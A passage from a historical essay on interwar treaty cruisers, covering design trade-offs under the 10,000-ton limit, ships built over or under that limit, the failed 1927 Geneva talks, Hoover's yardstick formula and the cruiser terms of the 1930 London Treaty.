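The ships also caused problems for the rest of the fleet. Without an escort, future aircraft carriers would need heavy guns and either great speed or strong protection. Destroyers were growing larger and faster, partly because a treaty cruiser was now a target worth a torpedo. The only real counter was the battlecruiser. The world had seven of these and, by the article's count, ten times as many treaty cruisers, a total that must include ships not yet started. The article expected navies to ask for a new, smaller kind of battlecruiser to hunt them. It concluded that the negotiators had apparently not realised that by limiting certain characteristics they were forcing a new type on every navy and raising costs "all along the line".

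This is one opinion, written with hindsight after the London conference of 1930, and the article contains two concessions that weaken it. American cruisers had to be nearly as large anyway for range, so they might as well have carried 8-inch guns. Treaty cruisers also used up money that could have gone into small, cheap ships for sinking merchantmen, and those ships would have been more dangerous to trade.

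Still, the article explains how a navy could doubt the treaty cruiser and order it anyway. It describes the ship as a type that no navy could do without. If an 8-inch cruiser is mainly useful for sinking lesser cruisers, a navy can think the whole class wasteful and still be right to want its share, as long as its rivals keep theirs. Giving the ships up would have made sense only if rival navies agreed to do the same.

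### York and Exeter

Britain tried a smaller ship on its own. Baldwin said in July 1925 that only some of the new cruisers would be 10,000-ton ships. The rest would be about 8,000 tons, "smaller and less expensive" in the words of the Evening Star's *Britain's New Cruisers* (1925). The Admiralty called the larger ships Class A and the smaller ones Class B. Only two Class B ships were built, *York* (laid down in 1927) and *Exeter* (laid down in 1928). They displaced a little over 8,000 tons and carried six 8-inch guns in three twin turrets, instead of eight in four.

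Britain chose smaller cruisers to save money and build more ships. On its long trade routes, an extra hull was more useful than an extra turret. Global Maritime History's *Royal Navy Cruisers* adds that smaller ships would let Britain build more within its treaty tonnage, but this cannot have been a legal reason in 1925, when the treaty set no total tonnage for cruisers and the Treasury limited their number.

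Estimates of the saving differ. The newspaper report *Smaller Ships*, from November 1928, said that a Class B ship would cost a quarter less than a large one. Global Maritime History puts the actual saving at only an eighth. Official estimates of 1929 put a Class A ship at 2.18 million pounds and a Class B at 1.8 million, a saving of about a sixth. At those prices, six Class B ships would cost Britain slightly less than five Class A ships.

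| | Five Class A | Six Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | £10.9 million | £10.8 million |
| 8-inch guns | 40 | 36 |
| Cost per gun | £272,500 | £300,000 |

So the choice depended on whether the navy needed more ships or more guns. Six ships were better than five for patrolling trade routes, but the five larger ships had four more guns in total for a fight between squadrons. Cruisers on trade routes were also likely to fight one against one, and there a Class B ship would be two guns short. Chamberlain's 1927 warning about ten large cruisers against twenty small ones described a more extreme version of the same problem.

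The 1928 report also said that Britain had decided to build no more 10,000-ton ships, and described their design as a failure. But in May 1929 the Admiralty ordered two more, *Surrey* and *Northumberland*. MacDonald, who returned to office the next month, suspended both in August and cancelled them in January 1930, to save money and as a gesture before the London conference.

No other navy followed Britain in moving to a smaller 8-inch cruiser. Japan had moved from 7,100 tons to 10,000 before Britain began *York*. By the end of 1930, the United States, France and Italy had not started any 8-inch cruisers of a smaller type.

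## Designing a cruiser to a fixed weight

Britain gave up a turret in *York* and *Exeter* to save money. The designers of the other treaty cruisers could use the full 10,000 tons, but that was still too little for everything their navies wanted.

Most of a warship's weight is in its hull, machinery, armour, and guns with their turrets. Before 1922, a designer who could not fit in everything the admirals wanted could propose a bigger ship, as the British Director of Naval Construction did when the naval staff wanted 33 knots on 10,000 tons. The treaty prohibited this, so a ton added to the armour had to come out of the guns, the engines or the hull.

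### What speed and armour cost

Extra speed added a lot of weight because the power a ship needs rises much faster than its speed. Italy's *Trento* class had engines of 150,000 horsepower for a designed speed of 36 knots, while the later *Zara* class had 95,000 horsepower for 32 knots. An eighth more speed took 58 per cent more power. The extra boilers and turbines also made the engine rooms longer, and longer engine rooms need more armour.

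A square foot of steel plate one inch thick weighs about 41 pounds. A cruiser's belt, the armour along its sides at the waterline, might be 300 feet long and 12 feet deep. Counting both sides, it would cover 7,200 square feet, so each inch of thickness would weigh about 130 tons. Thickening the belt from 3 inches to 6 would add nearly 400 tons, or 4 per cent of the treaty allowance, and the decks, turrets and magazines would still need armour.

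The warship reference site Navypedia gives the total weight of armour in Japan's *Myoko* class as 2,052 tons, about 20.5 per cent of the 10,000 tons allowed. That left 7,948 tons for the hull, 130,000-horsepower engines, ten 8-inch guns, the crew and their stores. Ammunition weighed much less. Italy's *Zara* class carried 157 shells for each of its eight guns, at 276 pounds a shell, for a total of 155 tons, or 1.5 per cent of the limit.

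In hearings before the General Board, US Navy officers argued over how to divide the weight. Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, describes how the Board sent every technical bureau a list of the qualities it wanted, the Bureau of Construction and Repair drew a ship to match, and advocates of speed, guns and protection then argued until they reached a compromise. The ships also had to be able to steam 10,000 nautical miles, because the Board was planning for a war in the Pacific.

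The designers treated the weight as fixed before they had settled the shape of the hull. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *10000 Ton Light Cruiser with Forecastle*, a preliminary American plan of September 1925, already has the treaty figure in its title. In it, the designers tried out a raised deck at the bow to keep the ship drier in rough seas, a feature the first American treaty cruisers did not have.

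### The first ships

The five navies divided the weight quite differently in their first 10,000-ton classes.

| Class | 8-inch guns | Designed speed (knots) | Belt armour (inches) | Nominal standard displacement (tons) | Actual standard displacement (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kent* (Britain) | 8 | 31.5 | None; 1-inch side plating | 10,000 | 9,750 to 9,870 |
| *Pensacola* (United States) | 10 | 32.5 | 2.5 to 4 | 10,000 | 9,100 |
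| *Myoko* (Japan) | 10 | 35 | 4 | 10,000 | About 11,000 |
| *Duquesne* (France) | 8 | 34 | None | 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| *Trento* (Italy) | 8 | 36 | 2.8 | 10,000 | About 10,340 |

Britain needed ships that could patrol distant trade routes in any weather, so the *Kent* class had a long hull with high sides. A long hull also needs less power to reach a given speed. The *Kent* class had 80,000 horsepower, while the *Pensacola* class had 107,000 and was one knot faster. But this design left little weight for protection. According to the online register *Allied Warships*, the designers gave up side armour for a protective deck. The one-inch plating on the sides could stop shell splinters but not shells. Only the magazines had thicker armour, in steel boxes with sides up to 4 inches thick.

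American designers put some of the *Pensacola* class's guns in triple turrets, which shortened the hull and saved weight. They used the saved weight to carry ten guns instead of eight. The ships had an armour belt, but it was no thicker than the armour on some cruisers with 6-inch guns, and an 8-inch shell could go through it.

France and Italy put more emphasis on speed. Sims and colleagues call their ships "interceptor" cruisers, which sacrificed range and other features for speed and armament. The French *Duquesne* class had no belt armour. The Italian *Trento* class had a thin belt and a narrow hull that made it faster but less stable. Italy gave up a great deal of armour for speed, but neither *Trento*-class ship quite reached 36 knots even on trials, when they ran very light, and their practical top speed in service was about 31 knots.

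On paper, *Myoko* looks better than all of these. It matched *Pensacola* in guns and belt, was faster, and also carried a heavy torpedo armament. Much of this advantage came from its extra weight, since it was about 1,900 tons heavier than *Pensacola* (last column of the table).

The type's weakness was publicly known. Scientific American published *The Treaty Cruiser* in November 1926, within days of the laying of *Pensacola*'s keel. The article's full title included the question of whether the ship was worth while, and its subtitle was "High Speed and Heavy Battery Offset By Poor Protection".

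### Van Keuren's criticism

Captain A. H. Van Keuren, a naval constructor who designed warships, was a technical adviser to the American delegation at the London conference of 1930. On 28 January he told the delegates that the 8-inch cruiser was "an artificial type" that violated "all tenets of good design". According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, he argued that the General Board had sacrificed protection in the American ships for speed and the additional weight of 8-inch guns.

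Admiral Hilary Jones, who had long spoken for the Board on arms limitation, answered that afternoon that the United States needed "cruisers of long range and greater power of survival", meaning the 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns. A senator asked whether he would prefer a 9,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns, which was closer to Van Keuren's thinking. Jones chose the 8-inch guns but wanted to keep the option of either.

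Van Keuren was not a disinterested witness, because Admiral Pratt, who had nominated him, supported a plan under which the United States would build fewer 8-inch cruisers than the Board wanted. But the design of the early ships supports what Van Keuren said about protection. Jones could fairly claim that they had long range, but it is harder to see how he could claim greater power of survival when their belts could not keep out the shells of their most likely opponents.

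Yet Van Keuren's argument was less damaging to the treaty than the word "artificial" suggests. The treaty limited total weight and gun calibre, but the General Board chose how many guns to fit and how fast the ships should be. A 10,000-ton cruiser with eight guns and a speed of 30 knots could have carried much more armour.

The U.S. Naval Institute article of 1931 made nearly the opposite complaint. It said designers had given up speed in the treaty cruiser to put more weight into guns and "life", its word for the ability to take punishment. Van Keuren thought the ships had too little protection for a fight between equals, while the article called them too slow to chase 6-inch cruisers. Both complaints were reasonable, and a larger ship could have met both. Within 10,000 tons, and with 8-inch guns, fixing one problem would have made the other worse.

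### The American surprise

The US Navy then found that its first treaty cruisers were lighter than the treaty allowed. *Pensacola* weighed about 9,100 tons standard, 900 below the limit. According to *Show New Cruisers Well Protected*, a newspaper report of the early 1930s, the first eight American treaty cruisers were each about 1,000 tons underweight. Together they were roughly 8,000 tons under the limit, nearly the weight of *York*.

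The report attributes the unused weight to the large margin for error that designers allowed because they feared a finished ship might exceed 10,000 tons. The navy also paid bonuses to builders who saved weight. The builders replaced rivets and overlapping plates with electric welding on a scale not seen before, and used aluminium and other light metals where they could. Nobody had planned how to use the combined savings.

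A large margin made sense when the navy chose it, because an overweight ship would have counted as a capital ship, while an underweight one would only have thinner armour than it could have had. But the navy learned the size of its error too late to correct it in the next class. *Pensacola* and its sister *Salt Lake City* entered service in the winter of 1929 to 1930, and the yards had laid down the six ships of the following *Northampton* class in 1928.

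This is some of the clearest evidence that the navy was designing to the limit. Senior officers nicknamed the first ships tinclads, and the report refers to "lost tonnage", a phrase that makes sense only in comparison with an allowance. If the navy had simply wanted a ship with certain guns, speed and armour, getting them all on 9,100 tons would have been a success. The limit gave the General Board an exact weight to aim for, although it did not create the Board's taste for large cruisers.

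Price reports that in 1931 the captains of the new cruisers asked for adequate armour on both the sides and the decks, and for more ammunition space. Admiral Schofield, by then commander of the US Fleet, was "greatly disappointed" that the ships rolled too much to launch and recover their aircraft at sea. Without aircraft to spot where their shells fell, the ships could not use the full range of their 8-inch guns. The Board told Construction and Repair to add bilge keels (long fins along the bottom of the hull that reduce rolling) and to work the captains' other requests into the plans for later ships.

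### From speed to armour

By the early 1930s, designers had moved towards thicker armour in the US Navy's *New Orleans* class, Italy's *Zara* class and a single French ship, *Algérie*.

| | Early class | Speed (knots) | Belt (inches) | Later class | Speed (knots) | Belt (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | *Pensacola* | 32.5 | 2.5 to 4 | *New Orleans* | 32.7 | 5 |
| Italy | *Trento* | 36 | 2.8 | *Zara* | 32 | 5.9 |
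| France | *Duquesne* | 34 | None | *Algérie* | 31 | 4.3 |

France and Italy gave up three or four knots of speed, but the United States gave up none because *Pensacola* had left part of the 10,000-ton limit unused. The *New Orleans* design came to about 9,950 tons, roughly 850 tons more than *Pensacola*.

The Americans also saved weight on weapons. The *Northampton* class went from ten 8-inch guns to nine, in three triple turrets instead of two triple and two twin, and later classes kept that arrangement. In 1930 the General Board dropped the cruisers' torpedo tubes. Price says that the Board wanted the weight for more 5-inch guns, aircraft, armour and boilers, and that it had little experience of cruisers using torpedoes in battle. Japan kept torpedoes on all its cruisers and practised using them at night, and American crews suffered as a result in the Solomon Islands during the Second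 World War.

Accounts of the armour on the later American ships conflict. According to Price, the Board gave the *New Orleans* class only enough to stop 5-inch shells, despite the worries of Rear Admiral G. H. Rock of Construction and Repair. According to the newspaper report, the later ships had deck armour thick enough to stop 8-inch shells out to a considerable range, and every batch had more deck and side armour than the one before. Price was describing hearings held in 1930, when the Board still thought the *Northampton* design satisfactory, a year before the captains' complaints arrived. The newspaper's account is probably closer to the ships as built, since a 5-inch belt would be far more than enough to stop 5-inch shells at normal fighting ranges.

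According to the report, some naval officers wanted still thicker decks on the last three ships, even if the ships were slower, but the high command wanted to keep the speed.

Italy's admirals also disagreed among themselves about whether to favour armour or speed. Those who preferred armour got the *Zara* class. In June 1930, with three of the four *Zara*s already under construction, Italy laid down *Bolzano*, which went back to 36 knots and a 2.8-inch belt. One ship of the fixed weight could not satisfy both groups, so Italy built both kinds.

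### Lawful ways to gain weight

Welding and aluminium were the simplest ways to save weight under the 10,000-ton limit. Italian designers also cut the number of propellers in the *Zara* class from four to two and used lighter machinery.

British designers saved weight on the *Kent* class by leaving off equipment they had planned to include. They left space for multiple-barrelled anti-aircraft guns and an aircraft catapult, but the ships entered service with older, lighter guns and no catapult. By the mid-1930s the British ships of the class were 150 to 250 tons below the limit, and designers thought they could find about 200 tons more. They used this weight for an armour belt 4.5 inches thick. In *Cumberland* and *Suffolk* they also added a large hangar, and cut the rear of the hull down by one deck to offset its weight.

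Paring down a hull to save weight was risky. British designers had built the similar *London* class to carry little more than its original load. When the navy rebuilt HMS *London* between 1938 and 1941, adding heavy superstructures towards the bow and stern, cracks appeared in the upper deck. Reinforcing the deck passed the strain to the lower hull, which then cracked below the waterline.

The largest lawful gain came from the definition of standard displacement, which left out fuel and reserve feed water. The breakdown below uses the midpoints of the ranges Navypedia gives for the *Kent* class as built.

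| | Tons | Share of full load | Counted by the treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship in standard condition | 9,810 | 73% | Yes |
| Oil fuel | 3,300 | 24% | No |
| Remainder, mainly reserve feed water | 360 | 3% | No |
| Full load | 13,470 | 100% | |

More than a quarter of the ship's fully loaded weight did not count toward the treaty limit. If the 10,000-ton limit had applied to full load, a cruiser with the same proportions would have had a standard displacement of only about 7,300 tons.

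*Pensacola* displaced 9,100 tons standard and 11,512 fully loaded, a difference of 2,412 tons. The first British treaty cruisers therefore carried about 1,250 tons more exempt weight than the first American ones, although it was the American delegates who had wanted fuel left out of the limit.

Fuel was exempt from the limit, but a full load still reduced a ship's protection because the ship sat lower in the water. By British figures, a *Kent* drew 17 feet 3 inches in standard condition and 21 feet 6 inches fully loaded. That difference would put the ship's belt about four feet lower, and much of it might be underwater.

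### Ships over the limit

Italy broke the limit deliberately. While the two *Trento* ships were still on the slipways, some Italian naval officers began to doubt that their thin armour would be adequate. They wanted a cruiser with a belt nearly 8 inches thick, eight 8-inch guns and a speed of at least 32 knots. The designers soon found that this was impossible on 10,000 tons. The naval command agreed to let the new ships exceed the limit, but told the designers to save as much weight as they could. They cut the belt to 5.9 inches and removed the torpedo tubes. The *Zara* class still displaced between 11,326 and 11,712 tons, 13 to 17 per cent over the limit.

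So the Italian command knew about the breach before the ships were built. It also seems to have wanted to keep the breach small, since it accepted a thinner belt than it had asked for. The extra weight was a large part of why the class had about three times as much armour as the *Trento* class. The *Trento* ships were only about 340 tons over the limit, or 3.4 per cent. Ordinary errors in estimating weights could have caused that excess, but it appears in the design displacement, so Italian designers had little reason to be surprised by it.

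It is harder to judge whether Japan cheated. The *Myoko* class came out about 1,000 tons, or 10 per cent, too heavy, but the smaller *Furutaka* class was overweight by a similar proportion. Its designers had aimed at 7,100 tons, and the ships came out at nearly 8,000. That was still so far below the limit that Japan gained nothing under the treaty by understating their weight. This suggests that Japanese designers were bad at predicting how much their ships would weigh, and that the *Myoko* overrun began as the same kind of mistake.

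The excess weight may have been an honest building error, but Japan knowingly declared a false figure. A navy can work out a finished ship's displacement from how deep it floats, so the Japanese navy must have known that *Myoko* was too heavy, yet it went on describing the class as 10,000 tons. Bringing the ships back under the limit would have meant removing a tenth of their weight, and no government was likely to do that to a new cruiser when no outsider could prove the excess.

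British ships exceeded the limit more gradually. They were legal when new, but refits added armour, aircraft and guns. *Allied Warships* puts the *Kent* class at 10,300 tons standard after changes made shortly before the war. *Kent* displaced 14,197 tons fully loaded after its refit, and subtracting the same fuel and water as before leaves a little over 10,500. The historian Leo Marriott writes that the five naval powers unofficially accepted refits that took cruisers up to 300 tons over the limit, an allowance *Kent* would have exceeded.

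The British were otherwise careful about small weights. They stripped down a twin 4-inch gun mounting to help keep the cruisers within the treaty limit, and later converted the mountings back to the standard pattern. This suggests that the Admiralty treated the limit as binding.

### What rivals could find out

A cruiser can't be weighed directly. To find its displacement, an inspector would have to read the depth marks on the hull, calculate from the builder's drawings how much water the hull was pushing aside, and subtract the fuel and feed water on board. An outsider could sometimes see the marks, but the drawings and the contents of the tanks were secret.

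The excess was also hard to see. Filling a *Kent*'s tanks lowered the ship 51 inches in the water, or about an inch for every 70 tons. At that rate, the lightest *Zara*, which was 1,300 tons over the limit, would have sat about 18 inches deeper because of the excess. An officer watching from another ship would not have known whether illegal armour or a recent refuelling had caused the difference.

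Japan made even this kind of observation difficult. Price writes that Japan let no foreign official visit any of its warships or naval bases, and that American intelligence reports on its navy contained very few hard facts. The General Board did not know how much the Japanese relied on torpedoes, even though torpedoes are easier to notice than an extra thousand tons.

The signatories never gave themselves a way to check a ship's weight, probably for several reasons. An inspector with enough information to verify the weight would also have learned a great deal about the ship's armour and weak points. The 1922 treaty was mainly about scrapping battleships and stopping work on new ones, which other governments could mostly confirm by counting. Jones, like the Japanese, also disliked outside interference. In his papers for the disarmament talks of 1926, he insisted that the United States should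 accept no limitation on its sovereignty, which would have been hard to reconcile with foreign officials checking the tanks of an American cruiser.

Even honest governments could mislead one another. At Geneva in 1927, five years after the treaty was signed, the British revealed that they had measured their battleships by an older method, in "legend tons." The Americans learned this only because the British told them. By the treaty's standard measure, the British battle fleet came to about 604,000 tons, which made the ratio between the three largest navies closer to 6:5:3 than to the 5:5:3 the Americans had aimed at.

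Britain learned by accident that the *Zara* class was far over the limit. During the Spanish Civil War, an explosion of aviation fuel damaged *Gorizia*, one of the four ships, and British dockyard staff discovered the excess weight when it put into Gibraltar for repairs. By then the ship had been in service for more than four years. A later American recognition manual, which shows the class with the smaller number of anti-aircraft guns it carried after a refit, still gives its standard displacement as 10,000 tons.

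## 1927 to 1930: from failure at Geneva to two categories of cruiser

The 1922 treaty did not limit how many cruisers each country could have. The United States, Britain and Japan tried to agree on a limit at Geneva in 1927, while the first treaty cruisers were still under construction, but failed. They reached an agreement in London in 1930. Most of the disagreement was between the Americans and the British, although the war planners of both navies thought Japan was the more likely enemy.

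### The offers at Geneva

In February 1927, President Coolidge invited the other four signatories of the Washington Treaty to a naval conference in Geneva. France and Italy declined. France wanted to negotiate over armies, navies and air forces together, and it feared having to accept equality with Italy in smaller warships too, according to Szudarek's *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)* (2014). The United States, Britain and Japan met on 20 June.

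Hugh Gibson, who led the American delegation, proposed extending the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The United States and Britain would each have 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers and Japan 150,000 to 180,000. Each navy could divide its total among ships of any size up to 10,000 tons.

William Bridgeman, for Britain, proposed two classes of cruiser. The three powers would fix the number of 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns, in the ratio 5:5:3. All other new cruisers would be limited to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. Bridgeman did not say how many cruisers Britain wanted, but the Admiralty had worked this out in April. It allowed five cruisers for every three capital ships, to work with the battle fleet, and added more to protect trade, based on the length of each country's sea routes and the traffic on them.

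| | With the fleet | Protecting trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| United States | 25 | 22 | 47 |
| Japan | 15 | 6 | 21 |

The naval staff called Britain's need for trade protection "absolute and not relative". On this view, Britain needed the 45 trade cruisers whatever its rivals built, so a ratio could not apply to them.

The Americans would not discuss cruisers until Britain gave them a figure. On 28 June the British told them privately that they wanted 15 large cruisers and 55 smaller ones, totalling about 600,000 tons. At the maximum sizes Britain had proposed, those 70 ships come to 562,500 tons. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* gives the claim as 70 to 75 cruisers, and 75 ships, with the extra five in the smaller class, come to exactly 600,000 tons. Both totals assume that every ship would be built to the maximum size, but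 the empire's 48 cruisers in service that February averaged just under 5,000 tons.

The American offer was just as hard for Britain to accept. If Britain built 10,000-ton cruisers, as its delegates thought it would have to, 300,000 tons would allow 30 of them.

### Why parity was so hard to agree

Britain had financial as well as strategic motives. Bridgeman told colleagues that the whole British plan would save more than 5 million pounds a year on capital ships and cruisers through the 1930s. A 10,000-ton cruiser cost about 730,000 pounds more than a 7,500-ton one, according to the estimate in Hansard (1927).

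The American delegates objected to the smaller ship partly because the United States lacked bases. Time's *international cruiser crux* reported that they also worried a 7,500-ton limit would turn more than 40 fast British liners into potential cruisers. Most cruisers would then have lacked the 8-inch guns that outclassed an armed liner.

The number of cruisers was also a poor measure of parity, because only ten of the 32 American cruisers in service, the *Omaha* class, were modern. Admiral Jones, the naval delegate, admitted at Geneva that the British were much stronger in newer cruisers, according to the press cable *DISARMAMENT CONFERENCE* (National Library of New Zealand). To reach equality, the Americans had to build many ships or the British had to scrap many.

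British ministers could not agree on whether to concede parity. Bridgeman told the Associated Press that Britain did not dispute the American claim to parity, meaning that the United States could build as many cruisers as it liked. Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, protested to the Cabinet that there could be no parity between a power "whose navy is its life" and one whose navy was for prestige, and that equal numbers would leave the Americans supreme. On 4 July ministers heard a more practical version of this argument, that British cruisers had to spread out along the trade routes while the Americans could gather theirs wherever they chose.

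The Cabinet heard that if the United States built 70 cruisers, Japan would demand 50, and then 70 would no longer be enough for Britain. So the Admiralty's "absolute" requirement depended on other navies. Churchill, who doubted that 70 was the minimum, thought a lower figure would calm the Americans and help avoid a race.

The governments had also prepared badly. Bridgeman wanted to surprise the American delegates with the British plan, and Prime Minister Baldwin forbade Lord Cecil, another British delegate, to tell them beforehand. Jones had stopped in London twice in the previous months and left believing that Britain accepted parity, and he was "entirely outraged" in Geneva.

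The two sides moved closer on tonnage. The Americans went up to 400,000 tons, the most the General Board would consider a real limit, and Time reported that both delegations had accepted 450,000 as a basis. That figure was too high for Japan. Gibson said the Americans could have been happy with either the British or the Japanese if the other had not been there.

By then the tonnage mattered less than the number of 8-inch ships. Jones assumed that a 400,000-ton allowance would let the United States build 25. Under the 5:5:3 ratio, the British figure of 15 would have given the United States 15 as well. The conference broke up on 4 August, and Cecil resigned from the government five days later in protest at its disarmament policy.

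### The Anglo-French compromise and the American programme

Britain next sought an agreement with France. In July 1928 the two governments announced a compromise under which the next disarmament conference would limit capital ships, aircraft carriers above 10,000 tons, submarines above 600 tons, and surface ships of up to 10,000 tons with guns above 6 inches. Price points out that these limits exempted the types each partner most wanted, the 6-inch cruiser for Britain and the coastal submarine for France.

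The General Board said that leaving 6-inch cruisers unrestricted amounted to "no limitation". The Secretary of the Navy copied its report word for word into his advice to the State Department, which used the same arguments to reject the plan. Jones suspected that Britain and France were combining against the United States. Relations between Britain and the United States were at their lowest point in this period, according to Hall.

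At the end of 1927 the General Board asked for 25 heavy cruisers in a five-year programme. The 1930 treaty would define heavy cruisers as those with guns above 6.1 inches. In February 1929 Congress approved 15, which brought the number of heavy cruisers built, under construction or authorised to 23. But the act allowed the president to suspend construction if the powers agreed on limits. With the ten *Omaha*-class cruisers, the total was 33 ships and just over 300,000 tons.

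This was almost exactly the upper figure that Gibson had offered at Geneva, so the conference's failure did not lead Congress to approve more cruiser tonnage than the United States had been willing to accept as a limit. But the United States had offered that limit on condition that Britain accept the same, and Britain was now free to build as many cruisers as it could afford. Britain faced 23 American heavy cruisers, eight more than it wanted for itself.

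### A formula for comparing cruisers

Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929 and wanted to end the deadlock. If one navy needed large cruisers and the other needed many small ones, equal tonnage would never satisfy both, but a formula might show that two unlike fleets were equally strong. Jones had suggested something of the kind to the State Department in February, and Gibson proposed it publicly at Geneva on 22 April. The newspapers called it the yardstick. Time reported that the British government put it aside until after the general election, but MacDonald took it up as soon as he returned to office. "We can do little now without the yardstick," he wrote in July, in a letter that the State Department printed.

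Jones's version was:

E = D × A × G

E is the ship's fighting value, D its displacement in tons, A a factor for age and G a factor for guns. The age factor is 1.00 for a new ship and falls by 0.02 a year, so at 20 years, the end of its expected life, a ship has 60 per cent of its original value. The gun factor is 1.00 for 8-inch guns and 0.96 for 6-inch guns.

Take an *Omaha*-class cruiser of 7,050 tons, finished in 1924, as it would stand in 1936. It would be 12 years old, so A is 0.76:

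E = 7,050 × 0.76 × 0.96 = 5,144

Under the formula, a new treaty cruiser would score 10,000, almost twice as much as an *Omaha*. Nearly all of the difference comes from size and age. The *Omaha*'s smaller guns lower its score only as much as two years of aging.

Jones rated the 6-inch gun so highly because crews could load it by hand and fire it quickly enough to deliver the same weight of shell as the power-operated 8-inch gun. He also thought it just as effective at normal battle ranges. Admiral Pratt later said the 6-inch gun fired nine shots a minute and the 8-inch three. With shells of about 100 and 250 pounds, the 6-inch gun would fire 900 pounds a minute and the 8-inch 750.

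This argument is odd coming from Jones, the navy's leading advocate of 8-inch cruisers, but he had other reasons for wanting them, mainly their range and ability to survive. Rating the 6-inch gun highly also helped the American case. Most British cruisers carried 6-inch guns, so the more those guns counted, the more ships the United States could claim it needed to match them.

Henry Stimson, Hoover's Secretary of State, explained the choice of factors in July 1929 in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)*. A new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns would be the standard for judging the rest. He left out speed and protection because he thought they were "entirely relative to the other factors". This was partly reasonable, since designers working to a fixed weight had to give up speed or guns to add armour. But the formula would give two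 new 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns the same score even if one had a thick armour belt and the other had none.

The General Board distrusted the whole idea, arguing that a navy's strength depended on the tasks its ships had to perform, which no formula could include. It also thought that the factors for age and guns were matters of opinion. The *Omaha* example supports this second objection. If G were 0.80 instead of 0.96, the ship's value would fall from 5,144 to 4,286 tons. For all ten ships the difference would be about 8,600 tons, most of the tonnage of a treaty cruiser.

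When Stimson insisted on a formula, the Board offered one without guns, E = D × A. Its age factor was more complicated than Jones's:

A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7) / K

Here n is the ship's age in years and K is a constant that sets how fast the ship loses value. The Board thought a cruiser kept half its value at 20 years, which makes K equal to 972. On that basis a cruiser keeps 86 per cent of its value at ten years and 50 per cent at 20. Jones's rule, also the work of American experts, gives 80 and 60 per cent.

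The Americans also kept their values for the yardstick secret from the British, so MacDonald could not check whether a proposed fleet came out equal. The yardstick was more useful politically, because it let both governments call unequal tonnages parity. Stimson remembered that Jones once dismissed it as camouflage.

### Twenty-one or eighteen

MacDonald accepted parity in principle, which made the 1929 talks much easier than those at Geneva. On 29 July he proposed 15 heavy and 45 light cruisers for Britain and 18 heavy and 20 light for the United States. The British ships would total nearly 376,000 tons. Stimson told Charles Dawes, the American ambassador in London, that he wanted 200,000 to 250,000 tons and thought Britain would have to stop almost all cruiser building until 1936. MacDonald pointed out that most of Britain's cruisers were already afloat, while most of America's were still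 in a building programme. Parity would therefore require the United States to build more cruisers rather than disarm.

In August he reduced the British demand from 60 cruisers to 50, and the two sides settled on 339,000 tons for Britain. The Admiralty, which had called 70 the minimum two years earlier, officially justified the cut by the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as an instrument of policy. But Britain's trade routes were as long as before, and the government, which wanted an agreement and wanted to save money, had probably decided to accept more risk.

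The number of American heavy cruisers was still unsettled. The General Board wanted all 23, and MacDonald would accept 18. On 11 September Hoover called the Board to the White House, where it presented a plan for 21. Hoover asked its secretary, Captain Ghormley, to work out on the spot what would match the 50 British cruisers. Using size and age, Ghormley got 21 heavy cruisers, the ten *Omaha*s and five new 6-inch ships. When he added the gun factor, the five new ships fell to four and a half. Hoover asked whether 21, 10 and 4 was the correct result, and the officers said it was.

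That afternoon the Board's members learned that Stimson was about to cable London that they accepted these figures as parity. They replied that they had only confirmed the arithmetic. After visits from the Secretary of the Navy and other officials, they agreed sometime after eight that evening to 21, 10 and 5, a total of 315,500 tons.

Britain and the United States were now three ships apart. The Press Association summarized the choice as three ships with 8-inch guns or four or five smaller ones with 6-inch guns. Jones's formula gives nearly the same answer. It rates three new treaty cruisers at 30,000 and a new 7,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns at 6,720, a ratio of about four and a half. MacDonald also suggested building the three ships at 10,000 tons but with 6-inch guns. The General Board saw no advantage in putting 6-inch guns on so large a ship, according to a September cable from Stimson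 published by the U.S. State Department.

The Hawera Star's *NAVAL PARITY* (1929) reported that in November Dawes called the difference a minor matter of 30,000 tons of cruisers out of 2,400,000. That is just over 1 per cent. But MacDonald was worried because Japan would claim cruisers in proportion to the American total. He told Stimson that 23 American heavy cruisers would mean 16 for Japan, and that 18 would mean 13, which Japan might agree to reduce to 12. Price attributes the 16 to the 5:5:3 ratio, but three-fifths of 23 is about 14. MacDonald's numbers fit the 70 per cent that Japan wanted.

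| American heavy cruisers | Japan at 60 per cent | Japan at 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 13.8 | 16.1 |
| 21 | 12.6 | 14.7 |
| 18 | 10.8 | 12.6 |

If the United States had 21 ships, Japan could therefore have claimed about 15, as many as the whole British Commonwealth. Britain had to spread its cruisers around the world, while Japan could keep all its own in the western Pacific. MacDonald said that Britain could not accept this, and neither could Australia and New Zealand, which relied on the Royal Navy for protection. Braisted found no sign in the American naval papers that Jones or the General Board had seriously considered what Japan would ask for.

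Stimson bypassed the Board and took Pratt to London as his chief naval adviser. Pratt wanted some 6-inch cruisers for night fighting and bad weather, when long range was of little use. The delegation's draft plan of January 1930 gave up three heavy cruisers, leaving 18, and in return raised the allowance for new 6-inch ships from 35,000 tons to 70,000. Jones was almost alone in objecting. He told the delegates that the British were repeating "on a reduced scale" what they had tried at Geneva. Van Keuren's attack on the 8-inch cruiser as an artificial type must have weakened Jones's case. Hoover approved the plan on 5 February.

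### The cruiser terms of the 1930 treaty

The powers signed the London Treaty on 22 April 1930. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the full text. Article 15 defined a cruiser as a surface warship, other than a capital ship or aircraft carrier, that exceeded 1,850 tons or had a gun above 5.1 inches. It put cruisers with a gun above 6.1 inches in sub-category (a), soon called heavy cruisers, and the rest in sub-category (b), or light cruisers. The dividing line was 6.1 inches rather than 6, probably because some navies used 155-millimetre guns, as France did in the *Duguay-Trouin* class.

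Article 16 set the most that each power could have on 31 December 1936, when the treaty expired:

| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (number) | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Heavy cruisers (tons) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
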